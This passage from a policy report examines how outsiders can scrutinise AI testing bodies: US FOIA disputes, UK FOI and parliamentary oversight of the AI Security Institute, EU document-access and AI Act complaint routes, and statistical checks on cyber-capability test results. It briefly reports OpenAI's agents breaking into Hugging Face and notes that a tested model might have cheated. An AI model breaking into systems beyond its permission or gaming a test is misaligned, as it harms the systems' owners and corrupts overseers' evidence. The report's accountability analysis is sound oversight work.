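That law protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government, such as details of a software flaw or a way to block an attack. A procedure for reviewing models doesn't obviously fit either description, nor does a list of organisations with early access. The agencies could argue that the documents contain or would reveal such details, but they should then be able to remove those passages and release the rest.

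Exemption 5 covers internal advice and legal privilege. The government invoked three privileges under it:

- The deliberative process privilege protects advice and drafts that come before a decision.
- Attorney-client privilege protects confidential legal advice.
- The presidential communications privilege protects exchanges between the president and his close advisers, and it can cover final documents.

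The deliberative privilege is hard to reconcile with what the White House told reporters. If the framework was complete by 1 August, it was adopted policy, and courts have long held that an agency cannot keep its working rules secret by calling them deliberation. If it was still a draft, the privilege could apply, but the White House had announced a completed framework that did not exist. Showing the framework to AI companies also weakens the claim that it is internal. Exemption 5 applies to records within and between agencies, and in 2001 the Supreme Court refused to extend it to papers that Indian tribes had sent to the Interior Department, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests in a dispute over water. AI companies have their own interests too. The government might answer that the companies saw a different version.

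Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request for the framework, told The Daily Signal that ONCD and the implementing agencies have no executive privilege. He is broadly right that they have none of their own, but the president's privilege may cover documents they hold. In a 2013 ruling that helps requesters, a federal judge in Washington ordered the State Department to release an unclassified presidential directive on global development that had circulated well beyond the president's close advisers. A framework that companies are meant to follow looks similar, although the ruling does not bind other district judges.

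The government's case is strongest for the draft executive order, which is an actual draft of a presidential document and contains lawyers' discussion. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington let the Justice Department withhold a legal opinion it had written for the FBI. The department is making the same argument elsewhere. In November 2026 it used all three privileges to withhold a memo on Trump's acceptance of a jet from Qatar, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *DOJ refuses to release Qatari jet memo* (2026). A White House official called this "standard procedure" in the Associated Press' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege* (2026).

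### Information that companies volunteer

Exemption 4 will probably matter most for AI testing in general. It protects trade secrets and "commercial or financial information obtained from a person and privileged or confidential". For years the hard question was what "confidential" meant. From 1974 the Washington appeals court applied a test that favoured requesters. To withhold information, an agency had to show that disclosure would probably make it harder to get necessary information in future, or would substantially harm the competitive position of the company that supplied it.

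A nuclear watchdog brought the case that changed this. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which collected candid reports on safety incidents at their plants. The institute gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission not share them. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an arm of Public Citizen, asked the commission for the reports. The full appeals court ruled against the group by seven votes to four in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). The majority held that information a company supplies voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The older, stricter test would apply only to information that the government had required companies to provide.

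The majority reasoned that a regulator depends on companies' goodwill for voluntary reports, and that companies would stop submitting them if they were disclosed. The Critical Mass project warned that agencies and industry could now keep information from the public by arranging for companies to volunteer what the agency could have demanded. The majority replied that the Act does not require an agency to use its powers to maximise what the public can see. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, dissented.

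The Supreme Court went further in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop received from the federal food stamp programme. The lower courts applied the stricter test and ordered disclosure, because the shops had not shown that substantial competitive harm would follow. A retailers' trade group appealed and won six to three. The Court dropped the requirement to prove substantial competitive harm and held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has assured its privacy. Justice Breyer, with Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, would still have required proof of genuine harm to the owner's business.

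Voluntary AI testing fits both rulings closely. A developer lends the government an unreleased model, perhaps with technical documents and the results of its own tests, though it has no duty to do so and does not normally publish such material. Trump's order also provides an assurance of privacy, because it calls for confidentiality and intellectual property protections for models under review. *New AI Executive Order*, a briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes those protections as critical for developers who want to stop their models from spreading, including through public disclosure requests.

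Arguing that the scheme is not really voluntary may not help. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and Mondaq's summary suggests that a company that declines may risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. But in 2001 the Washington appeals court held that the test is whether the agency had legal power to demand the information, not how obliged the company felt. Protect Democracy's complaint that no statute supports the framework therefore makes it easier for the government to treat company submissions as voluntary. The distinction has mattered less since *Argus Leader*, because even information given under compulsion can qualify as confidential.

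These precedents protect only information that comes from a company, so they don't cover rules that officials wrote themselves. The agencies claimed Exemption 4 only for the messages about trusted partners, not for the framework, arguing that the partners' names derive from confidential customer lists that ONCD had received. A customer list is plausibly a business secret, but the government at least partly decided which customers could have a model early. In 2023 the appeals court held that the Bureau of Prisons had not justified withholding the names of companies that supplied an execution drug. It reasoned that information does not become commercial merely because its release might cause a company to lose business.

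The government's test results fall between these cases. Officials produce them, but a detailed report may reveal what the developer supplied. Passengers' advocates ran into a similar difficulty when they sought records on the Boeing 737 MAX. Requesters can also rely on a 2016 amendment that lets an agency withhold an exempt record only if it foresees harm to an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. But under Exemption 4 they cannot ask the judge to weigh the company's privacy against the public's interest in safety, which British and EU law on access to documents allows to some extent.

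### Delay

Protect Democracy got its refusal 84 days after it asked. By then, a month had passed since 30 September, the date it had given as a reason for urgency, and OpenAI had released its new flagship model, Astra. This was quick by American standards. The Freedom of the Press Foundation asked for the memo on the Qatari jet in May 2025. The Justice Department agreed to expedite the request, then estimated that it would need 620 days to process the one document. The foundation sued that July and received its refusal in November 2026, nearly 18 months after the request.

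Most people who request records do not sue, and they wait in a growing queue. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in the 2025 fiscal year, a million more than a decade earlier, and that their backlog was the largest ever. The Education Department took an average of 171 days to process a simple request. Adam Marshall, who wrote the paper and has litigated records requests for journalists for more than a decade, says many reporters have given up using the Freedom of Information Act for anything with a shorter deadline than a book. Staff cuts have made the delays worse. In April 2025, layoffs emptied the records office of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and another watchdog group, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, sued over it.

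A lawsuit can force an agency to answer sooner, but the case itself can take years. The Critical Mass project lost its case eight years after making its request. Agencies will probably have revised the AI framework several times before any final judgment on the version of 31 July, but a ruling that officials cannot keep such rules secret would still help anyone who requests a later version.

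## What can outsiders demand of the bodies in Britain and the European Union?

British and EU law both give outsiders a right to see public records, including those of the bodies that oversee AI. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost no legal duties that a critic could enforce, so outsiders depend on records requests and on Parliament. The EU's AI Act adds complaint procedures and advisory seats, but most are open only to companies or to experts the Commission picks.

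### Requesting records about the British institute

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone, in any country, ask a British public authority for information it holds. The institute isn't a separate legal body, so its parent department responds to requests about it. That was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, and it is now the Cabinet Office. Being part of a department helps requesters because it keeps the institute within the Act, whereas Parliament excluded ARIA, the research-funding agency it set up by statute in 2022.

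The department has 20 working days to reply, or longer if it needs to weigh the public interest. A requester who disagrees with the answer can ask for an internal review and then complain, free of charge, to the Information Commissioner, who can order disclosure. Either side can appeal to a tribunal. A British requester can get a binding decision without a lawyer, whereas Protect Democracy went to court within a month to press its American request.

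Requesting information in Britain is cheap but often slow. DSIT missed the 20-day limit on one request, and the Information Commissioner gave it another 30 calendar days to answer, according to the decision summary *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (Information Commissioner's Office, 2026).

### What the department can withhold

Several of the Act's exemptions could apply to the institute's work.

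| Section | What it protects | Does the public interest count? |
|---|---|---|
| 22A | Unfinished research that someone intends to publish | Yes |
| 23 | Information from or about the intelligence agencies | No |
| 24 | National security | Yes |
| 27 | Relations with other countries | Yes |
| 35 | The making of government policy | Yes |
| 36 | The effective conduct of public affairs, such as frank advice | Yes |
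| 41 | Information that somebody outside the department gave in confidence | Only as a defence to a claim for breach of confidence |
| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Yes |

Where the public interest counts, the department may withhold the information only if the case for secrecy outweighs the case for disclosure.

Security is the obvious ground for refusing records about tests of cyber-attack or weapons capabilities. The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2025) explains how the Commissioner applies section 24. Secrecy must be "reasonably necessary" for national security, and there must be a real possibility of harm, though not necessarily direct or immediate harm. In January 2025 somebody asked for reports on the 2024 general election from a DSIT unit that tracks online disinformation, and for the number of posts the unit had referred to social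 media companies in June 2024. DSIT had deleted all but one of a contractor's reports under its retention policy. It withheld the remaining report and the June figure, but disclosed that there were 180 referrals for the year.

DSIT reversed its position once the Commissioner started investigating. In October 2025, nine months after the request, it released the report with some passages blacked out and disclosed that the June figure was ten. The Commissioner upheld the remaining redactions, so the requester lost the formal decision, but his complaint had already got him most of what he wanted. The Commissioner also read the full report, which no outside critic could have done.

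Section 23 is harder to overcome because it has no public interest test. The Act's list of security bodies includes GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, but not the institute. Records of the institute's work with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre could therefore be exempt from disclosure, however harmless their contents.

The department would probably rely on sections 41 and 43 to withhold information that developers supply. Section 41 covers only information that the department obtained from somebody else, so a developer's technical documents would fit. Test scores are a harder case, as in the United States, because officials produce them. Section 43 could cover them if disclosure would harm a company's business. In ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), the Commissioner let DSIT use sections 36 and 43 to withhold parts of its records of ministers'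 meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment.

The closest ruling to one on an AI test report came in June 2026, after someone asked the Home Office for information about its evaluation of AI tools it had piloted for processing asylum claims. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) records the Commissioner's decision that the department could withhold the information under section 35, as part of making policy, and section 41, as information given in confidence. The Home Office had already published a research note with the main results. A ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* gives some of them. Specialists removed 9% of the AI's case summaries from the pilot because they were inaccurate or incomplete, and 23% of the users who worked with the rest were not fully confident in them.

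Those figures are useful, but outsiders cannot check how the evaluators arrived at them. The Cabinet Office could make the same case for secrecy about the institute's tests, since they inform policy and rest partly on what companies supply. A requester could point out that the Commissioner's decisions do not bind him in later cases, and that once ministers have taken a policy decision, the department can no longer use the section 35 exemption for the statistics behind it. Test scores are arguably statistics, though someone would have to identify a decision that they informed.

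### What requesters have obtained

The most important information released about the institute so far concerns its advisers. In September 2024 somebody asked DSIT for the declarations of interest of Matt Clifford and Saul Klein, who both held government roles and owned shares in Faculty, an AI company that has worked for the institute. Clifford sat on the institute's advisory board. He is also the ARIA chair whose move to Anthropic drew a complaint from the Commons science committee in 2026.

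DSIT's *Response* (2024) formally refused to supply the declarations because they were already available elsewhere. Clifford's declaration was available only because DSIT had published it online that day, citing the wider public interest. DSIT also released the terms of his appointment to lead a government review of AI policy, including the steps agreed to manage his conflicts of interest. It withheld the value of his shares as personal data and said it had no total for the number of conflicts. Within days it had published registers of interests for its boards and advisers and added one for Ian Hogarth, then the institute's chair. By February 2025, DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024) included a note that he had sold his Faculty shares.

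The request almost certainly prompted the publication, but there is no evidence that it prompted the sale. A register can also omit interests that the rules don't require people to declare. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment* reported that Clifford's register listed direct shares in 43 companies but not stakes held through Entrepreneur First, the investment company he co-founded. Entrepreneur First held one of these stakes, about 12% of the health technology firm Accurx, for him and other investors.

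Persistence worked in another case. In September 2024 the institute announced an invitation-only conference in San Francisco, with room for 90 people, on companies' safety frameworks. A requester asked for the names of the invited people "and/or the organisations they will represent". DSIT's *Response* (2024) came within a week but withheld the individuals' names as personal data and did not list the organisations. The requester wrote back the next day, and DSIT then listed more than 40 organisations, including companies, government bodies and groups that scrutinise them, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute.

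Narrow requests tend to do better than broad ones. In March 2025 DSIT released the prompts that Peter Kyle, then its secretary of state, had typed into ChatGPT as part of his job (DSIT's *FOI2025-00120* (2025)). A month later, DSIT (2025) rejected a request for the prompts that four other ministers had entered into any generative AI system. It cited section 14, which lets a department refuse a request that would be too burdensome.

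The tribunal may side with a requester when the Commissioner does not. Thomas Elsbury asked the tax authority, HMRC, about its use of generative AI. HMRC would neither confirm nor deny that it held the information, and the Commissioner accepted that. Elsbury appealed without a lawyer and won (First-tier Tribunal, *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner*, 2025). The judges gave "considerable force" to his argument that using AI in core tax work raises serious questions of fairness and openness, and found that the harm HMRC predicted was speculative (Society for Computers and Law, *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools*). HMRC had to say whether it held the information and, if it did, either release it or claim another exemption. The ruling doesn't bind other tribunals, but it gives requesters an argument against a department that refuses to acknowledge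 a test.

Departments sometimes don't disclose which models have been tested. Officials have given totals, such as the 16 models the institute tested in a year, according to MLex. But in January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. In a reply reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Narayan said the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested, because of commercial and security sensitivities. A records request for the same list would be worth making, because the Commissioner would have to decide whether the mere fact of a test, which companies often announce themselves, is sensitive.

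### Why British courts have little to review

In a judicial review, a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, meaning that it had the power to do what it did, followed a fair procedure and reached a decision that a reasonable body could have reached. The court does not decide whether an AI test was any good. A claimant needs a "sufficient interest" in the matter, and judges have often accepted that campaign groups have one. The claim must normally reach the court within three months.

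Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* presents a legal opinion that the Home Office probably acts unfairly, and therefore unlawfully, by not telling applicants that AI tools are helping to assess their cases. The opinion comes from a campaign against the tools, and the document reports no court endorsing it. But the argument is familiar and gives judges what they need to work with, because an official decides whether a person may stay in the country and the law requires that official to be fair.

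The institute's tests of a model don't change anyone's legal rights, and the institute has so few statutory duties that a claimant would struggle to name a rule it had broken. A claim that its conclusions were irrational would also be very hard to win, because judges give experts wide latitude on technical questions.

Some general duties do apply to the institute because it is part of a government department. The Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to consider how their decisions affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups. In 2020 Ed Bridges, a campaigner backed by the civil rights group Liberty, won a case against South Wales Police, partly because the Court of Appeal found that the force had not done enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased. Outsiders might have been able to make a similar argument in February 2025, when ministers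 took bias out of the institute's work, but the time limit for a challenge passed long ago.

Courts also expect a department to follow its own published policy unless it has a good reason not to. If the institute published a policy on when it reports its results, a watchdog might be able to hold it to that policy, which gives cautious officials a reason not to write one.

The Parliamentary Ombudsman investigates poor administration in government departments, but complaining to it is unlikely to help. An MP must pass the complaint on, and the person complaining must have suffered an injustice. A campaign group that thinks an evaluation was weak does not meet the second condition.

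### What Parliament has asked

Campaigners often work through MPs, who can ask questions that outsiders have no legal right to have answered. Select committees can summon witnesses, but this power is limited here because the institute's staff are civil servants, who by convention give evidence on behalf of ministers. In its inquiry into AI, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, reserved its last session for Narayan.

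In May 2024 the Commons science committee expressed concern about reports that companies had not given the institute the pre-release access to models they had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. It also wanted the next government to send Parliament a quarterly review of its approach to AI regulation. Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025 and wrote to the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, ten days after the announcement (Kyle (2025)). The committee could comment on the change but did not take part in the decision.

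Onwurah's letter of September 2026 was more pointed. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, she asked Narayan what rules require companies to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also asked, about Clifford's job at Anthropic, whether the government would ever consider a conflict of interest too serious to manage by having someone step aside from particular decisions (House of Commons). She gave him two weeks to respond and said she intended to publish his reply, which puts some pressure on a minister even though no rule compels a full answer.

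Two committees then called for legislation. The human rights committee asked for a single AI regulator, as Wired-GOV's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* reports. In November the Commons business committee made more detailed proposals in its report *Guardrails for Growth*. The committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, the institute to supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce the rules, with powers to pause training or block a release. Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists the ten weaknesses the committee found in British safeguards, including a lack of powers to access models, a lack of independent checks on developers' claims, and poor protection for whistleblowers.

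None of the ten deals with how the institute accounts for its own work. The proposal would still help the institute's critics, because a regulator with statutory duties would give courts something to review, and separating the two bodies would let each notice the other's mistakes. But a new regulator that relied on the institute for all its evidence would have trouble finding flaws in that evidence.

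On 30 November Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the other committees. He read out parts of the institute's letter to him, including its warning that AI could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control" it (LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*). The government published the letter the same day, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relies on Politico. Section 35 exists to protect records such as advice to a prime minister. Ministers published this letter because it suited them, and they could as easily have withheld it.

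### Documents held by the European Commission

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, and people and organisations based in a member state, a right of access to documents held by the EU's institutions. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Commission handles requests for the Office's documents. Applicants don't have to give reasons. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can extend that once. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider. If it refuses again or doesn't reply, the applicant can go to the EU's General Court or the European Ombudsman.

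The Commission must refuse to release a document if disclosure would undermine public security, international relations or a person's privacy, however strong the public interest in the document. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of an inspection or investigation, or would seriously undermine its own decision-making, unless an overriding public interest justifies release. Applicants seldom persuade a court that such an interest exists. They can still ask for the parts of a document that no exception covers.

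The EU's courts let the Commission refuse access to some kinds of file without examining each document. In 2010 the Court of Justice allowed it to presume that disclosing its files on state aid investigations would harm the investigations, and the Court later extended this presumption to merger cases. If the AI Office opens a formal case against a model's developer, the Commission will probably claim the same presumption. That would keep outsiders from seeing how the AI Office is handling the case while they could still influence it.

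Article 78 of the AI Act imposes a duty of confidentiality on the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act, who must protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and the conduct of investigations. The duty applies "in accordance with Union or national law", so it probably doesn't replace the right of access, but it gives officials another reason to treat what companies send them as commercially sensitive. Article 78 also refers to the exceptions in the EU's law on trade secrets, which protect people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing in the public interest.

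Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models promise to send the AI Office reports on the safety of their most powerful models. They have to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Anyone can request the full reports from the Office, but would probably get heavily redacted versions at best.

A case about an AI lie detector suggests how judges might treat such a request. The EU had funded iBorderCtrl, a research project to detect deception in travellers at its borders. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, asked the agency that managed the grant for the project's documents. In 2021 the General Court ruled that the agency had been wrong to refuse everything, because some documents discussed the ethics and legality of the technology in general and did not reveal the developers' methods. It upheld the refusal of documents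 about the tools themselves. Breyer appealed and lost in 2023. By analogy, a requester has a better chance of obtaining the AI Office's general reasoning about risk than its assessment of a named product.

Outsiders have had more success getting access to rules. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that the Commission should have given two non-profit groups access to technical standards on toy safety, because the standards form part of EU law. Companies will be able to use similar standards to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the ruling makes it hard to keep those standards behind a paywall.

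### Seats and complaints under the AI Act

The AI Act contains four routes by which people outside government can advise or complain.

| Articles | Route | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | Advisory forum | Members whom the Commission appoints, including from civil society |
| 68 and 90 | Scientific panel, which can send alerts | Independent experts whom the Commission selects |
| 85 | Complaint to a national authority | Any person or organisation |
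| 89 | Complaint to the AI Office | Companies and others who build AI systems on somebody else's model or their own |

The EU AI Act's advisory forum gives technical advice to the Commission and the member states' AI Board. The Act requires the forum to balance commercial and non-commercial interests, so campaign groups should get seats. The forum writes opinions when the Commission or the Board asks for them, but its members cannot demand documents or make the Commission respond. The forum must also publish a yearly report, which could become a useful record of any advice the Commission ignores.

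The scientific panel has more influence. Its experts must be independent of AI developers and declare their interests publicly. In June 2025 the Commission invited applications for 60 places. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" that sets out the facts and its reasons. The Commission may then demand information from the company or evaluate the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information for the panel's own work. The Commission can decline in both cases.

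A campaign group can't send a qualified alert, but it can give its evidence to members of the panel, who are free to act on it. But Article 78 binds the experts to confidentiality, so they may be unable to tell the group what the AI Office found or why it did nothing.

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act is the only complaint route open to everybody. Since August 2026, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale in a member state. The authority must take the complaint into account but doesn't have to open a case. Many governments were late in naming their authorities. Complainants also have fewer rules to cite than lawmakers first planned, because a delay to parts of the Act became law in July 2026. The duties on high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. *Advocating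 for AI Accountability and Governance*, a study by the international civil society alliance CIVICUS, describes how the Commission proposed the delay under pressure from the technology industry and the Trump administration.

The Act gives the Commission, rather than national authorities, the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. An NGO that thinks a developer has understated a new model's dangers has no formal right to complain to the Commission, because Article 89 gives that right only to a "downstream provider". This is someone who builds an AI system containing a model and supplies the system to others.

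Three ways round this remain:

- The NGO can write to the AI Office anyway, and the Office can use the information, but the NGO has no right to a reply on the merits.
- It can persuade a national authority to ask the Commission to act, which Article 88 allows.
- It can complain about a product instead of a model. Where one company makes both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office can itself act as the market surveillance authority for the product, and Article 85 arguably applies.

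An NGO might also become a downstream provider by offering the public a simple chatbot built on a model, since the Act's definition includes systems supplied free of charge. The Commission might well treat that as an abuse of the procedure.

None of these routes covers complaints about the AI Office itself, so someone who thinks it has been too lenient with a company has to use a route outside the AI Act.

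### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Outsiders' largest role so far was in drafting the code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they meet the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission began the drafting in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society, divided into four working groups. Independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the text, and participants commented on three drafts. The chairs published the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

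Article 56 gives model providers and civil society different roles in drawing up a code. The AI Office may invite providers to "participate", while civil society organisations "may support the process". The Commission planned additional workshops with the chairs for providers only, because the code would bind them, and promised to share the minutes.

In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued that developers had privileged access. They said developers could discuss the drafts directly with the chairs, while most other participants sent written comments and voted online for the questions they wanted answered in large meetings. The Commission replied that everyone had had the same opportunity to take part. That was true of the written comments and the large meetings, but not of the workshops it had set aside for developers.

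Civil society groups also objected to the code's contents. The third draft moved risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, onto a list that companies could choose to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested, and Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the process. The final code requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether a model poses other risks, including to fundamental rights, but they have much more discretion in deciding whether it does.

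It is hard to tell how much the workshops contributed to this. The chairs may have agreed with safety researchers that the four risks were the most urgent. They also needed companies to sign, because a voluntary code that no developer accepted would have achieved little. Meta refused to sign even the final text, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The companies' threat not to sign probably mattered more than their extra meetings, and a different workshop format would not have given NGOs a comparable threat.

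Having many groups involved did not by itself give civil society much influence. CIVICUS counts 150 groups in the coalition that campaigned on the AI Act itself, but only 17% of the organisations in its international survey try to influence how AI is developed, used or regulated. Few organisations have the staff to comment on three long technical drafts within weeks.

### The European Ombudsman and the EU's courts

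The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho since February 2025, investigates maladministration by EU bodies. EU citizens and residents, and organisations registered in the EU, can complain within two years, but must first raise the matter with the body concerned. Unlike her British counterpart, she accepts complaints from people who were not themselves harmed. She can inspect the Commission's files, including confidential ones, but her recommendations are not binding.

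The European Ombudsman's remit covers the AI Office because the Office is part of the Commission. She could examine whether the Office answered letters, managed conflicts of interest or gave stakeholders a fair hearing when it organised the code of practice. She would probably not decide whether its assessment of a model was scientifically sound.

In 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the Ombudsman that Commission officials had apparently used ChatGPT to prepare a reply to a request for documents, because web links in the reply carried the chatbot's tag. The Ombudsman is strongest on complaints like this, about how the Commission treats the public, but they do little to establish whether the AI Office supervises developers properly.

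Suing the Commission over its supervision is much harder than complaining. Since 1963 the Court of Justice has held that people can challenge a decision addressed to somebody else only if it affects them in a way that sets them apart from everyone else. In 1998 it applied that test to Greenpeace and rejected its challenge to EU funding for power stations in the Canary Islands. An NGO that objected to a lenient decision about an AI company would face the same obstacle. But if the Commission refuses the NGO's request for documents about that decision, the NGO can challenge the refusal in court without proving any special interest, because the refusal is addressed to it.

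## How can outsiders check an institute's technical findings?

Courts and ombudsmen will rarely decide whether an AI test was any good, so outsiders have to judge that for themselves. They can do much of this without special access. They can look for gaps in the published method, estimate how much of the result could be due to chance, rerun the test on publicly available models, compare the result with other evaluators' findings, and list the models that never got a report.

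### Gaps in the published method

A test score depends on decisions the testers make before the model starts. They choose which version of the model to test, how many attempts it gets and how much computing power it can use. They also decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability, for example with better tools or clearer instructions.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed most of these choices when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control. The last column of the table comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Testers measure how much computing a model uses by counting tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes.

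| What to look for | Why it matters | What AISI disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Developers change a model without changing its name | The name only |
| Attempts | A few attempts leave a lot to chance | 10 |
| Computing budget | A model may fail only because it ran out | 100 million tokens per attempt |
| Elicitation | Poor tools or instructions lower the score | Testers told the model to attack and gave it network access, but the post has no list of its tools or prompts |
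| Human baseline | It indicates how hard the task is | About 20 hours, an estimate |
| Conditions | Real networks may be harder to attack | No active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms |

The model's name was not enough to identify what AISI had tested. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, a copy of the same model saved later in its development, did better than the one tested earlier. If AISI had not explained the difference, readers would have assumed that both sets of results came from the same checkpoint.

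When AISI states how many hours of human work a model can do, the human baseline is uncertain too. AISI also uses shorter tasks, known as capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden code. It timed experts on just over a third of these tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those.

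Outsiders can also check whether the wording of a conclusion claims more than the test showed. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of the ability they were meant to measure, or no definition. AISI was fairly careful in its wording about Mythos Preview. It concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A newspaper that presented this result as the chance of breaking into a bank would be going beyond the test.

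### What ten attempts can show

Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and the newer version completed it in 6 of 10 in May. Ten attempts per version are too few to establish that the model had become twice as good at the task.

A Wilson interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit an observed result reasonably well. If p is the share of successes, n the number of attempts and z is 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), the interval is:

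(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 10, the centre of the confidence interval is (0.3 + 0.192) ÷ 1.384, or about 36%, and the margin is about 25 percentage points either way. The same calculation works for the other models that AISI ran ten times on this test. Claude Opus 4.6 must have had no successes, because AISI called Mythos Preview the first model to finish.

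| Model | Completed attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31 to 83% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap widely, but that doesn't settle whether the versions differ, so it is better to test the difference directly. If both versions were equally capable, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 37% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%. Those 84 attempts could use 8.4 billion tokens, at up to 100 million each.

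An outsider can still conclude that the April version could finish this attack, because one genuine success proves it. Even the low end of the interval, an 11% success rate, is worrying because an attacker can keep trying. Ten independent attempts at that rate would include at least one success about two times in three.

The newer version is probably better at The Last Ones, but the counts do not show that. AISI also had evidence from Cooling Tower, a second simulated network, which the newer version finished in 3 of 10 attempts and the April version had failed to complete. The counts also do not give a success rate for real attacks. The interval accounts only for chance, not for a budget that was too small, a simulation that was too easy or a model that cheated.

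The shaded bands in AISI's charts of this test show the best and worst runs at each budget, not confidence intervals. The institute has released statistical software, including HiBayES, which models uncertainty across groups of tests, and optstop, which keeps a test running while the result is still uncertain. Outsiders can reasonably ask the institute to report intervals beside headline counts.

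### Why the computing budget has to be public

In July 2026 AISI warned that tests with small computing budgets understate what AI agents can do, including how dangerous they are in cyber-attacks. Such tests could distort decisions about whether to release a model, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

AISI's *More compute, more capability* includes figures with the warning. No model finished The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of the short cyber tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. AISI also estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most advanced models, it was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

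Long tasks use more tokens, so a token cap cuts off the hardest ones first. Newer models also make better use of extra computing, so a low cap hides some of the progress from one generation to the next. Among models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget, which shortens the estimated doubling time by about three eighths. AISI and the security company Irregular had reported the basic problem in March in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

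The research behind the warning, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), covers more than cyber-attacks. The researchers tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five attempts per task and token budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. More tokens helped a great deal in advanced mathematics and command-line work, but much less on a medical benchmark, where every model levelled off within the usual budget. METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, similarly says that a single score is fine if extra spending barely changes it, but that otherwise the measure has to take spending into account.

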